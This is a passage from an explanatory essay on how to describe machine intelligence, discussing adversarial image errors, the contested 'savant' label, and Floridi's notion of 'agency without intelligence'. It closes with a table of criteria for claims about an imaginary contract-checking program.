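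We should therefore expect a capable machine to make mistakes that no person would. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program misidentifies what it shows. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the programs are responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics have taken the errors as proof that the programs never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who cite these experiments, add that optical illusions fool people too, and nobody infers from this that people lack general intelligence. Likewise, a machine's high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has the wide abilities the score might suggest in a person. A single error or success proves little, but repeated failure across a whole field would show that a system lacks ability there.

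The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" for AI systems that far exceed people in some abilities and fall well below them in others. She warns that anyone who expects machines to become like us before they surpass us may be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this warning but acknowledge that many autistic people object to the idea of savant syndrome.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's distinction between familiar and unfamiliar intelligence gives a further reason not to call machines "savants". They observe that a typical college student may find the intelligence of a person who can name the weekday of any date less familiar than a dormmate's. But that person has a human brain and body and grew up among other people, so by their account the person's intelligence must be far more familiar than a language model's. The word "savant" therefore makes the machine seem more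 human than it is and the person less so. Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to this mistake when they compare AI systems to "nonhuman animals and neuroatypical people" because all can have unfamiliar patterns of ability. They mean the comparison as a criticism of narrow standards, but critics raised a similar objection when Steven Pinker grouped autistic people with robots and chimpanzees.

A non-disabled adult is no better as a guide to what a machine can do. We can safely infer that most adults who can add can also count the people in a photograph, but we can't infer this about a machine. If the machine fails to count them, we also can't infer that it has the other difficulties of a disabled person who fails at the same task. We therefore have to test each of the machine's abilities separately.

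### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, proposed a different change of vocabulary. He argued that language models process the form of a text and not its meaning, so they do not think, reason or understand. But they can still act successfully and learn to do better, unlike a sea wave, which has effects but can't learn to have different ones. Floridi concluded that people had created a new kind of agency that could succeed without intelligence. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes his later account, in which "artificial agency" is distinct from animal purposes, mechanical processes and human intentions.

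The reason for the proposal is practical. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, he wants us to ask what kind of agents AI systems are and what their presence demands of us, instead of debating whether they really think. This is useful for a court, which doesn't need a theory of thought to decide who pays when a system makes a harmful purchase.

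But Floridi supported his denial of intelligence partly with mistakes that ChatGPT made in early 2023, such as failing to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Current models answer such questions easily. He can still say that they process only form, but then he needs to explain why processing form so successfully is not a way of reasoning. Striano suggests in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether solving problems amounts to intelligence probably depends on how we define the word.

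"Agency" is also a disputed word. Wong (2025) complains that Floridi and many others simply assume that artificial systems are agents. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* rejects Floridi's claim that the models lack intelligence but questions whether they are agents, because an agent is something that things can be "up to". Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, divides agency into goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system can have more of one and less of another, so agency, like intelligence, is hard to measure on a single scale.

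Floridi argues that language models have agency but no intelligence, while Chen, Belkin and colleagues compare the same kind of system to an oracle, which is intelligent without being an agent. They could describe a chatbot's behaviour in much the same way. Much of their disagreement comes from their definitions, though they also disagree about whether the chatbot reasons.

The name Penrose suggested, "artificial cleverness", changes less. In everyday English "clever" is close to "intelligent", so many listeners would not notice that Penrose was denying that the machine understood anything. One advantage is that the name still credits the machine with solving hard problems. "Agency" draws attention to what a system does and who is responsible for it, so it suits a program that books flights or moves money better than one that only proves theorems. But the word may suggest that the system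 has intentions, and could make it easier for a company to blame its software.

### What a careful speaker could state

Anyone who calls a machine intelligent, or denies that it is, can avoid most of these misunderstandings by saying which of the following they mean. The examples are about an imaginary program that checks contracts.

| Criterion | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | What the system can do, and where it fails | It finds contradictions in leases and sales contracts but misses them in insurance policies |
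| Novelty | Whether it can handle cases unlike those it has met | It does equally well on kinds of clause that were absent from its training |
| Learning | What it can learn after training, and from how many examples | It applies a new rule correctly after three examples but forgets it the next day |
| Process | How it reaches its answers, if anyone knows | Tests suggest that it compares what the clauses require and does not just match their wording |
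| Experience, if claimed | Whether the speaker thinks it feels anything, and on what evidence | The speaker makes no claim either way |

Lawyers deciding whether to rely on the program need to know the range of what it can do and how it copes with unfamiliar contracts. They can decide without knowing whether it experiences anything. Someone who says the program isn't intelligent because it feels nothing should state that reason, or the lawyers may think they are being warned that it will miss contradictions.
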